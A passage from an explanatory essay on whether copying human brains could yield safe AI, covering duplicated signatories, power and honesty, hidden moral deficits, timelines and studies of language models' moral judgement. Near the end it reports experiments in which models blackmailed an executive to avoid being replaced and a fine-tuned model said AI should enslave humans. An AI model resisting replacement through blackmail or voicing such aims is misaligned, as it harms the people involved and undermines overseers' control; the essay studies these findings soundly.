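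If Byrnes is right, compassion and spite come from the same circuit, so even a copy of a kind person would contain the machinery for enjoying an enemy's suffering. A supporter could reply that kind people have this machinery too and mostly behave well, and that it would be unreasonable to demand that a copy be better than anyone alive. But people behave well where others can watch them, argue with them and stop them, and a copy might not face those checks.

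### A copy with more speed, numbers or power

All the evidence of the woman's honesty comes from a life lived at normal speed, among people about as powerful as she is. A copy of her running a thousand times faster would experience a twelve-hour wait for a reply as 500 days. Nobody has seen how decent people behave after years of such waits.

Duplicating her would cause a different problem. Suppose that a payment needs three signatures, and that each of three people has a 10% chance of approving a fraudulent one. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve it is

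0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If three identical copies in the same situation always decide alike, the chance is still 10%. The safeguard depends on the signatories being different people.

The effect of power on honesty is harder to predict. Byrnes has noticed that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A machine powerful enough never to get caught might not have that thought. But he also worries about lying when the other person wouldn't much mind, and people sometimes care how a fictional character would judge them. He concludes that pride in one's own honesty could survive great power, but only under the right conditions, and nobody has yet worked out what those are.

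Engineers could test the copy by making it believe it had such power. That would mean deceiving it, as OpenMind deceives Emma in Bradley and Saad's story, and a clever copy might suspect it was being tested.

### Which changes are safe?

People who copied a human brain would be unlikely to leave it unchanged. They might want to remove its grief at losing its old life, or let it work without sleep. They could undo a change that went wrong, but only if they noticed the problem.

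Koenigs's patients show how hard it might be to detect a moral deficit in a copied brain. If engineers accidentally left a copy with the same loss of guilt and empathy as these patients, it could still pass an intelligence test and an interview about ethics.

The makers would probably also have to introduce changes to finish the copy. Where they lacked data, they could train the missing parts until the whole copy worked, much as the makers of the digital sphinx trained its decoder. But a copy trained to work well might not resemble the original person. The rules by which connections between neurons change over hours and weeks are especially uncertain. A copy with slightly wrong rules might return the wallet on its first morning, then gradually develop a different personality, as people sometimes do after taking a drug for a long time.

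### Would an emulation arrive in time?

People who hope to make AI safe by copying brains also need to finish a copy before other kinds of AI become too powerful to control. This seems unlikely, because many people expect AGI sooner than even Zanichelli and colleagues expect a human emulation.

Advanced AI could speed up the science, but some steps would still take time. Researchers would have to grow neurons and watch how they change, prepare and scan a brain, and test the whole process on mice before trying it on a person. This could easily take more than a year, even with ample funding and an AI doing the intellectual work.

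The first copies would also be expensive to run. If the state of a person's synapses takes up 3 petabytes, or 3 million gigabytes, and each chip holds 80 gigabytes, one copy needs

3,000,000 ÷ 80 = 37,500 chips

just to hold it in memory. Engineers might find ways to reduce that, but they probably couldn't run many trustworthy copies at high speed to supervise other AI systems.

Partial success might even make things worse, because discoveries about how the cortex learns could help companies build more powerful AI long before anyone could copy a person. Research on innate drives, such as Byrnes's, carries less of this risk because it is more about what people want than about how they become intelligent.

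### Language models as a test case

Some machines already reproduce much of human moral judgement without copying a brain. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect.

That result is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and it was never as impressive as it sounds. Suppose people rate three acts at −2, 0 and 2, and a model rates them at −4, 0 and 4. The correlation is exactly 1, even though the model's praise and blame are twice as strong. Comparing averages also hides how much people disagree, and Ying and colleagues consider that disagreement part of being human-like.

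In a 2025 study, Dillion and other colleagues asked Americans to rate advice from a newer model, GPT-4o, and from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the philosopher's. This shows that the model can write moral advice that people like, which doesn't necessarily make the advice good.

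Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found larger differences between language models and people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But when breaking a moral rule would do more good than harm, the models favoured doing nothing even more strongly than the people did.

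Most of the models also tended to answer "no", however the researchers worded the question. A model with this bias might say "no" when asked whether to report a friend's fraud, and "no" again when asked whether to keep quiet about it. People didn't show this bias. The researchers traced both biases to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Developers presumably meant that training to make the models more helpful and less harmful, so this is a real example of a change with unintended moral side effects.

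In *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model might perform well by imitating moral reasoning it has read. To tell the difference, they suggest testing models on unusual cases, such as a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. A model that merely matches patterns might wrongly label this as incest.

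A machine could have moral competence, meaning that it responds to the right considerations, without working like a human brain. This competence matters for safety because it makes the machine more likely to behave well in situations that nobody tested.

Even a machine that recognises an action is wrong may still do it. In a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, models managed email for a fictional company. They learned that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs of one version of the experiment. Some models noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then went ahead. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the figure doesn't measure how often models would do this at work, and developers have since replaced those models.

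Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that modifying a model can have unpredictable effects. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The examples contained nothing about ethics. Afterwards, on a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

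Researchers discovered this change by testing, without knowing the mechanism. Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined the insides of models that had changed in this way and found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally questionable characters in the training text. Strengthening the pattern produced the bad behaviour, and suppressing it reduced the behaviour. Developers can now check for this pattern when they modify a model, though it is far from a complete account of how a model makes moral decisions.
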